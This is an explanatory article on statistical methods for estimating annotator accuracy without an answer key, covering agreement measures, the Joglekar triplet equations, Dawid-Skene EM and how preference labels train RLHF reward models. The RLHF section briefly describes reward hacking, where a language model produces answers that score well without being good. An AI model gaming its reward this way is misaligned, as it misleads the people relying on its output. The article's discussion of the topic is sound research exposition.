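# Estimating annotator accuracy without an answer key, and the reliability of human feedback for training AI

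## What it means to score an annotator without an answer key

Many machine learning systems learn from labelled data, and people supply many of the labels. An annotator looks at an item, such as a photograph, a patient record or a web page, and picks a label for it. Annotators make mistakes because some items are hard, the pay per item is usually low, and a few people click through without looking. People who use the labels want to know how often each annotator is right, but projects that need annotators seldom have all the correct answers to check against.

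Sometimes the correct answers exist in principle but cost too much to obtain. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) discusses software that classifies suspicious regions on medical scans as malignant or benign. Only a biopsy can confirm which they are, though not always, and biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous. Developers therefore often train such software on the opinions of several radiologists, who frequently disagree. Opinions can also be very cheap. *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a 2011 talk by Ipeirotis, reports that workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks rated websites for adult content at 2,500 sites an hour for $12, while a student intern rated 200 an hour for $15. At those prices, a project can pay several people to label every site and use the pattern of their agreement to estimate each person's accuracy.

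Suppose three annotators look at the same ten web pages and say whether each contains profanity. The top row holds the true labels (the correct answers), which nobody would see in practice.

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
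| Annotator B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator C | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An annotator's accuracy is the probability that they give the true label. On these ten pages, A is right nine times and B and C six times each, so the best guesses at their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%. An annotator's skill is twice their accuracy minus one, so a perfect annotator has skill 1 and a coin-flipper has skill 0. The estimated skills are 0.8 for A and 0.2 each for B and C.

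If the organiser knew the true label of page 9, that page would be a gold item, and the organiser could immediately see that B and C were wrong. Vaughan (2018) notes in the survey *Making Better Use of the Crowd* that some methods require gold items and others do not.

### One coin or two

The simplest model of annotator error is the one-coin model. As *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) describes it, each annotator has a single probability of being right, whatever the true label is. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) use the model for yes-or-no questions and write an annotator's accuracy as (1 + θ)/2. They call θ reliability, which is the same thing as skill, and it is negative for an annotator who is wrong more often than right. They also assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common among the true labels.

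That last assumption matters more than it may seem. B and C never looked at a page, yet their skill is 0.2 rather than 0 because six of the ten pages contain profanity, so always answering "yes" is right 60% of the time. On an evenly split set, their accuracy would fall to 50% and their skill to 0.

The two-coin model deals with this by giving each annotator two accuracies, which Raykar and Yu's team call by their medical names, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the true label is "yes", and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it is "no". A has a sensitivity of 5/6 and a specificity of 4/4, while B has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. If each annotator's two accuracies are equal, the model reduces to the one-coin model, as *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out.

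Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, base a score on sensitivity + specificity − 1. This sum is zero for anyone whose labels do not depend on the item, such as someone who always answers "yes" or who answers "yes" at random three times in ten. For A it is 0.83. Unlike accuracy, the sum does not depend on how common each true label is, and it equals skill when the two labels are equally common.

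Two numbers are not enough to describe an annotator when there are more than two possible labels. A confusion matrix is a table giving, for each true label, how often the annotator gives each possible label, and the Dawid-Skene method of 1979 estimates one for every annotator. Ipeirotis uses such a table to show that one real worker, asked to rate sites from G (general audience) to X (pornographic), labeled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but also labeled 99.2% of the X sites G. If 85% of sites are G and the rest are X, a worker who always answers G has an error rate of only 15% and looks better than a conscientious worker who is right 80% of the time on both kinds, whose error rate is 20%.

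An annotator with low accuracy can also give useful labels, if the errors are regular enough. Ipeirotis gives a confusion matrix for the chief executive of the company AdSafe, who rated sites one step too severely. The executive labeled 80% of the G sites PG and every PG site R, which makes an error rate of 73%. But in this matrix only G sites receive the label PG, so anyone who knows the matrix can correct every PG label to G. Only the R labels stay ambiguous.

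Most methods for scoring annotators without an answer key also assume conditional independence: given an item's true label, learning that one annotator erred does not change the odds that another did. Two good annotators will still agree on most items, because both usually give the true label.

Raykar, Yu and their colleagues assume that annotators' answers are independent of one another given the true label, but admit in a footnote that this is not true in general. Almost every radiologist spots an advanced cancer, so a correct answer from one suggests that the case was easy and that the next radiologist will probably be right too. On hard cases, several annotators tend to make the same mistake.

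Whether errors count as shared depends partly on the model. B and C are both wrong on pages 7 to 10, which would be very unlikely if they were independent one-coin annotators. Under the two-coin model, each has a specificity of zero, so the true label "no" on those pages is enough to explain both errors.

### Agreement, and what kappa corrects

The agreement rate of two annotators is the share of jointly labelled items on which they give the same label. In the table, B and C did no work, yet they agree on 100% of the pages. A agrees with each of them on 50%.

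Even honest annotators sometimes agree because they have made the same mistake. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2013) gives the example of two annotators who are each 80% accurate on a two-way task. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. But an annotator with 95% accuracy and one with 70% would also agree on 68% of items, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish the two pairs. Bonald and Combes show that each annotator's accuracy can be estimated with at least three informative annotators, provided that their average skill is positive.

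The usual refinement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the definition

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the agreement that would arise by chance if each annotator kept to their own mix of labels but handed them out without regard to the item. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value.

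For A and B, $P_o$ is 0.5. A answers "yes" half the time and B always does, so $P_e$ is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and kappa is 0. For B and C, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Kappa thus removes the agreement that comes merely from two people favouring the same label.

Kappa does not show which annotator is right, so the kappa of 0 between A and B does not identify A as the careful one. A given kappa also does not correspond to a given accuracy. Two annotators who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 82% of yes/no items. If the two true labels are equally common, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% of the items are truly "yes", each annotator answers "yes" 86% of the time, so chance agreement rises from 50% to 76% and kappa drops to about 0.25, although both annotators are still 90% accurate.

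*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two annotators checked samples of the output of a pipeline that tracks AI harms through social media commentary, and they judged the great majority of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 wherever one of them chose the dominant answer every time, because observed and chance agreement are always equal when one person never varies, however good that person's judgement is. The paper therefore also relies on raw agreement and on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to lopsided labels, and both were high. This is reasonable evidence that the two annotators gave mostly the same answers, but not that the one who never varied would have noticed a bad output.

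The bigger problem with agreement measures is that they don't detect mistakes annotators share. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer on a two-way task have a kappa of 1. In James's terms, agreement measures assess reliability, which is how consistently annotators apply a scheme, but not validity, which is whether they are measuring the right thing.

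### Scoring people against the majority

One substitute for the answer key is the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter used it for quality control when they paid workers to pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They compared each worker's labels with the current majority, warned the poor performers, and blocked five of the 228 workers, though they later let one back in. This method is probably fine for catching the very worst workers, but it gives a biased estimate of accuracy even when conditional independence holds perfectly.

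Three independent annotators might each be 70% accurate on yes-or-no items. One of them disagrees with the majority only if both others vote the other way. This happens when the annotator is right and both others are wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, or when the annotator is wrong and both others are right, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. These add up to 21%, so each annotator matches the majority 79% of the time, nine percentage points above their true accuracy.

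The excess arises because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority. The majority of the three is right on 78% of items, but a fourth person who is also 70% accurate and has no vote would match it only 61% of the time. The majority's mistakes lower that person's score, and they have no vote to offset this. Both effects shrink in a larger panel. With five such annotators, each matches the majority about 75% of the time, and the figure approaches 70% as the panel grows.

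Majority scoring also understates the differences between annotators. If two colleagues are each 70% accurate, a third annotator with accuracy p matches the majority of the three with probability 0.51 + 0.4p. Someone who guesses by coin flip scores 71% and an expert who is 95% accurate scores 89%, so a true gap of 45 points appears as 18.

If annotators share errors, the less accurate ones can rank above the more accurate ones. In the table of web pages, the majority answer is always "yes", so B and C score 100%, while A, the only one who read the pages, scores 50%. Raykar and Yu's team describe the same problem with one true expert and a majority of novices who all make the same mistake. Adding annotators does not help if they make that mistake too.

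### How preference labels train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) outlines the standard version. Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers and ask which is better, since comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Each choice is a preference label, and the item is the prompt together with its two answers. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers the second. The true label in this example is a matter of fact, but in many other comparisons it is much less clear that a true label exists.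 The developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They usually assume that the probability of an annotator preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the annotator prefers it with a probability of about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

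The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because if it drifts too far it may produce answers that score well without being good (reward hacking). Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same preference labels. In its basic form, the fitting step treats all annotators as interchangeable, so a careless annotator's label counts as much as a careful one's. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that give each annotator a reliability parameter, which controls how closely that person's choices follow the underlying scores.

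## Three workers who only agree or disagree

If three people label the same yes-or-no items, a project can estimate each person's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013) worked out this method for crowd workers in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They use the one-coin model and assume that everyone labels every item, errors are conditionally independent, and every annotator does better than chance.

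### From agreement rates to accuracies

Let annotators 1 and 2 have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and skills $s_1$ and $s_2$, so that $a_1 = (1+s_1)/2$ and likewise for annotator 2. On a yes-or-no item they agree if they are both right or both wrong. Their agreement rate $q_{12}$ is therefore

$$q_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) = \frac{(1+s_1)(1+s_2) + (1-s_1)(1-s_2)}{4} = \frac{1+s_1s_2}{2}$$

Two coin-flippers would agree half the time, and any agreement beyond that comes from skill. Rearranging gives $s_1s_2 = 2q_{12}-1$, so the agreement rate of a pair is enough to work out the product of their skills. With three annotators there are three such products. Multiplying the two that contain $s_1$ and dividing by the third leaves

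$$s_1^2 = \frac{(2q_{12}-1)(2q_{13}-1)}{2q_{23}-1}$$

and the other two skills follow in the same way. (Joglekar and colleagues define $b_{12}$ as the number of disagreements but then use $b_{12}/n$ as the agreement rate. The equations only work if $b_{12}$ counts agreements.)

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the agreement rates are 0.74 for annotators 1 and 2, 0.66 for 1 and 3, and 0.62 for 2 and 3. Someone who sees only these rates can compute $s_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $s_1 = 0.8$ and the first accuracy is 0.9.

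In practice the rates come from a limited number of items. On 100 items, the standard deviation of the third agreement rate is about five percentage points, so annotators 2 and 3 could easily agree on 57 items instead of 62. The table shows the effect of such an error when the other two rates are exact.

| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimate from 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | Estimate from 0.74, 0.66, 0.57 |
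|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 102% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 65% |

The only solution of the equations is an accuracy of 102%, which is impossible. Annotators 2 and 3 now seem to agree so rarely that both must be fairly inaccurate. But annotator 1 still agrees with each of them as often as before, which is more often than even a perfect annotator would.

Nutrition researchers have the same trouble with the "method of triads", which compares a food questionnaire, a 24-hour recall and a biological marker to estimate how well each tracks what people eat. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* covers ten studies that used it and lists implausible coefficients among the method's problems.

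Even so, the equations avoid the bias of scoring people against the majority. Joglekar and colleagues simulated annotators with error rates of 20% or 30%. With three annotators, majority scoring was off by about six percentage points on average, with little difference between 200 and 500 items. The equations' average error fell from 5.5 points with 200 items to 3.0 with 500. With five annotators and only 200 items, though, majority scoring was slightly better (3.4 points against 3.6), presumably because its bias is smaller in a larger panel and the equations give noisier estimates.

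### Why two annotators are not enough

The agreement rate between two annotators gives one equation with two unknowns, their skills, so very different pairs can have the same rate, as in the previous section's 68% example. More items don't help, because they only make the estimate of the product of the two skills more precise. A third annotator who flips a coin doesn't help either. Bonald and Combes show that if everyone else has zero skill, the probability of any pattern of answers depends on the two remaining skills only through their product.

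We can conclude even less from two annotators if we don't assume they are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) considers language models that grade other models' work. If two of these judges disagree about an answer, they cannot both be perfect graders, but if they agree, we can't conclude anything about either one.

If we know how common each true label is, we can use that information in place of the third annotator. Joglekar and colleagues suggest adding an imaginary annotator who always answers "yes". If 80% of the items are truly "yes", this annotator is 80% accurate, and a real annotator's agreement rate with it is the share of items on which they answered "yes". Someone who is 90% accurate would answer "yes" on 74% of the items. However, this method depends heavily on the one-coin model. A person who leans towards "yes" regardless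 of the item would also agree with the imaginary annotator more often, so the equations would overestimate their accuracy.

### The mirror solution

The equations give the square of each skill, so its sign has to come from other information. If the three accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30% instead of 90%, 80% and 70%, every skill would change sign, but the product of any two skills would stay the same, and the agreement rates would again be 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. Agreement rates alone therefore can't show whether the three workers are usually right or usually wrong.

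Joglekar and colleagues rule out the mirror solution by assuming that everyone is better than chance. This is usually fair for people who are trying to do the task, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose annotator 3 misread the instructions and is right only 30% of the time. The agreement rates become 0.74, 0.34 and 0.38, and the possible skills are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. Bonald and Combes only require the average skill to be positive, which selects the first set and shows that annotator 3 is usually wrong.

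Some combinations of agreement rates have no solution. If one rate is below a half and the other two are above it, $s_1^2$ is negative. If errors are independent, sampling error can produce this pattern, but the workers' skills alone cannot.

### Annotators who are close to guessing

The formula for annotator 1 divides by $2q_{23}-1$, the product of the other two annotators' skills. If annotator 3 is nearly guessing, that product is close to zero, and so is $2q_{13}-1$ in the numerator. The estimate then depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers, both with sampling error.

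Suppose annotator 3 is 52% accurate, while annotators 1 and 2 are still 90% and 80% accurate. Their true rates of agreement with annotator 3 are 0.516 and 0.512. On 1,000 items, each observed rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 0.53 and 0.505 would not be surprising. Those rates would put annotator 1's estimated accuracy at 135%. If the second rate fell below 0.5, there would be no estimate. The estimate for annotator 1 fails only because annotator 3 is barely better than chance.

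*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the same calculation to combine noisy sources of labels, which may be people or simple programs. Its upper bound on the estimation error grows as the inverse fifth power of the smallest skill, so halving that skill makes the bound 32 times larger. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors may grow more slowly. But Bonald and Combes prove that, for any method, the number of items needed for a given precision grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the skills available for comparison, so halving those skills requires about 16 times as many items.

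With a larger group, a method can avoid relying on weak annotators. For example, Bonald and Combes's triangular estimation scores each person against the two other annotators whose answers are most strongly related. Fu and colleagues instead take the mean or median of the estimates from all possible trios. When they used a single randomly chosen trio for each source, the score of the combined labels dropped by 23.8 points on average.

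### Putting an interval around the estimate

An annotator who gets one of three gold items wrong and another who gets ten of thirty wrong have the same estimated error rate, but the evidence against the second is much stronger. Joglekar and colleagues wanted confidence intervals mainly so that a project would not dismiss annotators who had been unlucky.

They start with an interval for each agreement rate $q$. Whether two annotators agree on an item is a yes-or-no event, so standard formulas apply. When the number of items $n$ is large, the 95% interval is $q \pm 1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. They give the Wilson score interval for smaller $n$, where it is more reliable. In the example with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, 1,000 items would give intervals of about 0.74 ± 0.027, 0.66 ± 0.029 and 0.62 ± 0.030.

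The next step is to find the highest and lowest accuracies that these intervals allow. Annotator 1's estimate rises with $q_{12}$ and $q_{13}$ and falls as $q_{23}$ rises, so it is highest at the top of the first two intervals and the bottom of the third, and lowest at the opposite ends. The resulting range is 80% to 103%, which is not very informative given 1,000 items.

The confidence level of this range is harder to determine because the three agreement rates come from the same answers and are not independent. Each 95% interval misses its true value 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three misses is at most 15%. This guarantees a confidence of at least 85%, or $3c-2$ for intervals with confidence $c$. Joglekar and colleagues show that the confidence is still at least 95% if the agreement rates are normally distributed and the formula is close to a straight line over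 the range. This is because the range allows for all three rates being off in the most damaging direction at once, which makes it wider than the combined error requires. Both conditions are reasonable with many items and skilled annotators, but the second fails when annotators are close to guessing, because the formula curves sharply there.

### Checking the intervals on real annotators

Joglekar and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets:

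- **Image comparison.** Nineteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at 48 pairs of sports photos and said whether both showed the same person. The researchers knew the answers.
- **Image filtering.** A total of 402 workers answered 60 yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an image showed the sky or was beautiful. The researchers took the majority answer as the true label.
- **Course grading.** Students in a Stanford online course graded 388 assignments that staff had also graded. The researchers turned grades of 0 to 2 into "fail" and 3 to 5 into "pass", and used the staff grades as the truth.

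For each confidence level from 5% to 95%, in five-point steps, they picked 100 random trios and computed an interval for each annotator's error rate. They then counted how often the interval contained the share of items the annotator actually got wrong. If the intervals are sound, 90% intervals should contain this measured error rate at least 90% of the time.

In Joglekar and colleagues' plot of the results, the intervals for image comparison and image filtering contained the measured error rate more often than the confidence level required, at every level. For course grading, they contained it slightly too rarely at confidence levels below 70%. Joglekar and colleagues consider this unimportant because nobody would want such low confidence, though they use 35% intervals in their own simulation of dismissing poor workers. The shortfall disappeared when they estimated error rates separately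 for "easy" assignments, on which more than 90% of students agreed, and "hard" ones, which were all the rest. It also disappeared when they used seven annotators at a time and scored each one against two "super-workers", whose answers were the majority votes of two groups of the other annotators.

The datasets did not fit the model. In all three, annotators agreed unanimously on some items and split almost evenly on others, so their errors were positively correlated, and their error rates also differed between "yes" and "no" items. The intervals still mostly contained the true values, which is encouraging, but wide intervals can do that even when the model is wrong. Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals were large. In the example trio, with 48 items, the 95% interval for $q_{23}$ would run from 0.48 to 0.76. The lower end is below a half, where the formula has no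 value, so the method cannot give a usable interval.

The image-filtering result is the weakest of the three. It measures an annotator's "error rate" as how often they differ from the crowd, so the test could not detect a mistake that most of the crowd made. A question like whether an image is beautiful also probably has no true label. The other two datasets have better answer keys, but the correlated errors could still make annotators look more accurate than they are. The ten web pages in the previous section are an extreme case. A agreed with B and C only half the time, so the equations give A a skill of zero.

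### Skipped items

Most crowd workers do not label every item. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) extends the method to such data and gives a way to narrow the intervals.

The earlier intervals allow for the worst-case error in all three agreement rates at once, but some of these errors cancel. If annotator 3 happens to get more items right than usual, $q_{13}$ and $q_{23}$ both tend to rise, and these increases have opposite effects on annotator 1's estimate. The new method calculates the estimate's standard deviation from how strongly each pair of agreement rates varies together and how sensitive the estimate is to each rate. In simulations with three annotators and 100 items, the average width of a 50% interval fell from about 0.11 to 0.07. In the example with 1,000 items, the 95% interval for annotator 1 shrinks from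 80–103% to about 85–95%.

The same formulas show how much precision is lost without an answer key. With 100 unlabelled items, the standard deviation of annotator 1's estimated accuracy is about eight percentage points, compared with three for 100 gold items. Matching the precision of the gold items would take about seven times as many unlabelled ones, and more if the other two annotators were less skilled.

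When annotators skip items, each agreement rate uses only the items that both members of the pair labelled. If there are 100 items, and one person labels the first 80, another the last 80 and a third the middle 80, the overlaps are 60, 70 and 70 items. How two rates vary together also depends on how many items all three people labelled, since rates based on mostly different items have mostly unrelated errors. If everyone labels a random half of the items, each pair shares only a quarter of them, and the intervals become about twice as wide.

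With more than three annotators, the method estimates each person's accuracy from several trios and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In a simulation with seven annotators who had labelled different numbers of items, the best weights gave 50% intervals about 0.05 wide, compared with 0.12 for equal weights.

On real data, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often at confidence levels near 100%, which Joglekar and colleagues attribute to annotators whose agreement rates were close to 50%. Removing everyone who disagreed with the majority on more than 40% of items largely solved the problem. This is a sensible way to protect the remaining estimates, but it relies on majority scoring to find the worst annotators before applying the better method.

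### More labels and different error rates

The one-coin model can misestimate accuracy even when errors are conditionally independent. Suppose three annotators are always right when the true label is "yes" but only 60% accurate when it is "no", and the two labels are equally common. Each annotator is then 80% accurate overall. Any two of them agree on every "yes" item and on 52% of the "no" items, so they agree on 76% of all items. From this rate, the one-coin equations give an accuracy of 86%, an overestimate that arises because the annotators make all their errors on "no" items.

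Joglekar and colleagues deal with this by estimating a full confusion matrix for each annotator, which also allows for more than two labels. A single agreement rate per pair no longer carries enough information. For each pair they instead make a table $R_{12}$ of how often annotator 1 gives one label while annotator 2 gives another, for every combination of labels. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two confusion matrices and $S$ is a diagonal matrix holding the share of items with each true label, then $R_{12} = P_1^{\top} S P_2$. Combining the three tables gives

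$$R_{12}\,R_{32}^{-1}\,R_{31} = P_1^{\top} S P_1$$

This is the matrix counterpart of the formula for $s_1^2$. The confusion matrices of annotators 2 and 3 cancel, leaving a kind of square of annotator 1's. Many different matrices have the same square, so the tables for pairs are not enough. The method also uses the answers annotators 1 and 2 gave on the items to which annotator 3 gave a particular label, and this determines the matrix except for the order of its rows. To order the rows, Joglekar and colleagues assume that each annotator is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. This plays the same role as assuming that everyone beats a coin flip.

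The number of entries to estimate grows with the square of the number of labels, so the intervals widen quickly as labels are added. None of the tests on real data used more than three labels. Joglekar and colleagues merged course grades from 0 to 5 into three levels, and word similarity ratings from 0 to 10 into two because no trio had rated more than 30 word pairs in common. In a third dataset, workers chose among three meanings of a word, but the second meaning was almost never correct. One of the matrices could not be inverted, so the researchers combined the second and third meanings. In tests on 50 trios from each dataset, coverage was close to ideal for the grades. For the other two datasets, it was higher than necessary at low confidence levels and about right at high ones.

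The mirror solution remains when annotators have a separate accuracy for each label. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports an exact solution for yes-or-no classifiers with independent errors, but it leaves two possible sets of accuracies. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge. If one classifier is either right on every item or wrong on every item, checking a single item shows which, and that also determines the accuracies of all the others.

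## Five anaesthetists and the Dawid-Skene method

The Dawid-Skene method estimates every annotator's confusion matrix and every item's true label together, instead of taking annotators three at a time. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, which contain errors and have no correct version to check them against.

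In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4, using a standard form about each patient. The first graded every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four graded each form once, for a total of 315 grades. There was no record of the correct grades. All seven grades matched for only 16 patients, and the first anaesthetist gave 13 patients different grades on different occasions.

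### The likelihood

The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The class frequency $\pi_k$ is the share of patients whose true grade is $k$. The entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ in anaesthetist $j$'s confusion matrix is the probability that they give grade $l$ to a patient whose true grade is $k$.

If patient $i$'s true grade were $k$, conditional independence would make the probability of all that patient's grades a simple product, with one factor for each grade given. Since the true grade is unknown, the model adds up these products over all the possible true grades, weighted by how common each one is. If $y_{ij}$ is the grade that anaesthetist $j$ gave patient $i$, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

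$$L(\pi,\theta) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The first anaesthetist contributes three factors for each patient and the others one each. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that maximize $L$. With four possible grades, each confusion matrix has 12 free entries, so the method estimates 63 numbers from 315 grades.

### The algorithm, step by step

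If someone knew the true grades, they could find the error rates by counting. If they knew the error rates, they could use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each true grade. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations:

1. For each item, set the probability $T_{ik}$ of each true label to that label's share of the votes. A patient with five 3s and two 4s starts with a probability of 5/7 for grade 3 and 2/7 for grade 4.
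2. Estimate the class frequencies and confusion matrices by counting, with each item split between the possible true labels in proportion to $T_{ik}$. The frequency $\pi_k$ is the average of $T_{ik}$ over all items. If $n^{(j)}_{il}$ is the number of times annotator $j$ gave label $l$ to item $i$, then
$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\, n^{(j)}_{il}}{\sum_i T_{ik} \sum_m n^{(j)}_{im}}$$
3. Recompute the probabilities of the true labels from the new estimates. $T_{ik}$ is proportional to $\pi_k$ times the product of the matching confusion-matrix entries, scaled so that each item's probabilities add up to 1.
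4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

Suppose three annotators have current estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever label is true, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The best annotator answers "yes" on an item and the other two answer "no". If the true label is "yes", these answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is "no", they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the true label is "yes" is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though two of the three annotators answered "no".

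In the next round, this item counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item. The best annotator gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer, and the others get credit for 0.2 each. Under majority scoring, the best annotator would get no credit and the others would get full credit.

With full confusion matrices, a vote's weight also depends on which label it is for. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. The first two votes multiply the odds of label 1 by 0.75/0.40 and 0.65/0.30, or about 4 together. The third annotator gives label 2 to 80% of the items where it is correct and only 10% of the others, so this vote multiplies the odds of label 2 by 8. Label 2 is also four times as common as label 1. The final odds are about 8 to 1 for label 2, and label 1, the majority's choice, has a probability of only 0.11.

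### The anaesthetists' error rates

The method assigned grade 1 to 18 patients, grade 2 to 19, grade 3 to five and grade 4 to three. The table shows how often each anaesthetist gave the same grade as the method. These counts are very close to the method's own estimates because, for almost every patient, it gave one grade a probability close to 1.

| Anaesthetist | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | All grades |
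|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three rounds) | 48 of 54 | 50 of 57 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 9 | 83% |
| 2 | 15 of 18 | 12 of 19 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 78% |
| 3 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 19 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 19 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 19 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 84% |

Anaesthetists 2 and 3 had the same overall accuracy but made different mistakes. Anaesthetist 2 rated six of the 19 grade-2 patients as grade 3 but was right about every grade-3 and grade-4 patient. Anaesthetist 3 was right about every grade-1 patient but only one of the five grade-3 patients.

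All 56 errors in the table are off by exactly one grade. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, compared the full model with a simpler one that treats all wrong grades as equally likely. They measured how well each model predicts a patient's grades when fitted to the other patients. The full model scored 11.7 points better on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 3.2. (The paper's text says that the simpler model is slightly preferred, but its figures show the opposite.)

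These rates measure agreement with grades that the method inferred from the same anaesthetists, so they would not reveal a mistake that all five shared.

### Zeros and local maxima

The first anaesthetist gave patient 12 a 2 all three times, and the others gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. The method assigned grade 3. Anaesthetist 4, who gave the 4, never gave a 4 to any patient with an inferred grade of 2, so the estimated probability of that mistake is zero. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings together, so this zero rules out grade 2, whatever grades the other anaesthetists gave.

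But the zero results partly from the method itself. If we count patient 12 as grade 2 and re-estimate the error rates, anaesthetist 4 has made that mistake once in 20 patients. Anaesthetist 3 has then never given a 3 to a grade-3 patient, so that anaesthetist's 3 for patient 12 rules out grade 3. The algorithm therefore keeps patient 12 in whichever of the two grades the patient has already been assigned.

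Each of these solutions is a local maximum, meaning that small changes to the estimates lower the likelihood, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. The likelihood, calculated from the published grades, is more than three times as high with patient 12 at grade 2. The algorithm started from the vote shares and stopped at the lower peak.

Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid this by adding a fraction of a count to every cell before calculating the rates. Pullin and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the model, with a prior equivalent to roughly eight imaginary grades in each row of each confusion matrix, 60% of them correct. They average over all plausible values of the error rates instead of choosing the single best set.

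The Bayesian version assigns patients 2, 12, 36 and 38 lower grades than the 1979 paper did. Patient 2 received five 3s and two 4s. The original method assigned grade 4, while the Bayesian version gives grade 3 a probability of 98%. The Bayesian version's grades are least certain for these four patients and patient 3, and almost certain for the other 40.

Nobody can say which version is right about the four. The original method's estimates for grade 4 rest on three patients, so the eight imaginary grades outnumber the real ones for every anaesthetist except the first. The result for rare grades therefore depends heavily on the prior. I would not trust either version's error rates for grade 4.

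### Swapped labels and better starting points

The Dawid-Skene model also has the mirror solution from the previous section. If we swap the names of two true labels, along with their class frequencies and their rows in every confusion matrix, the likelihood stays the same. With four grades, there are 24 equally good solutions that differ only in the names. Starting from the vote shares usually leads to the sensible solution, because the most popular label for each item is usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators always give wrong answers, though they saw no sign of such annotators in their own data.

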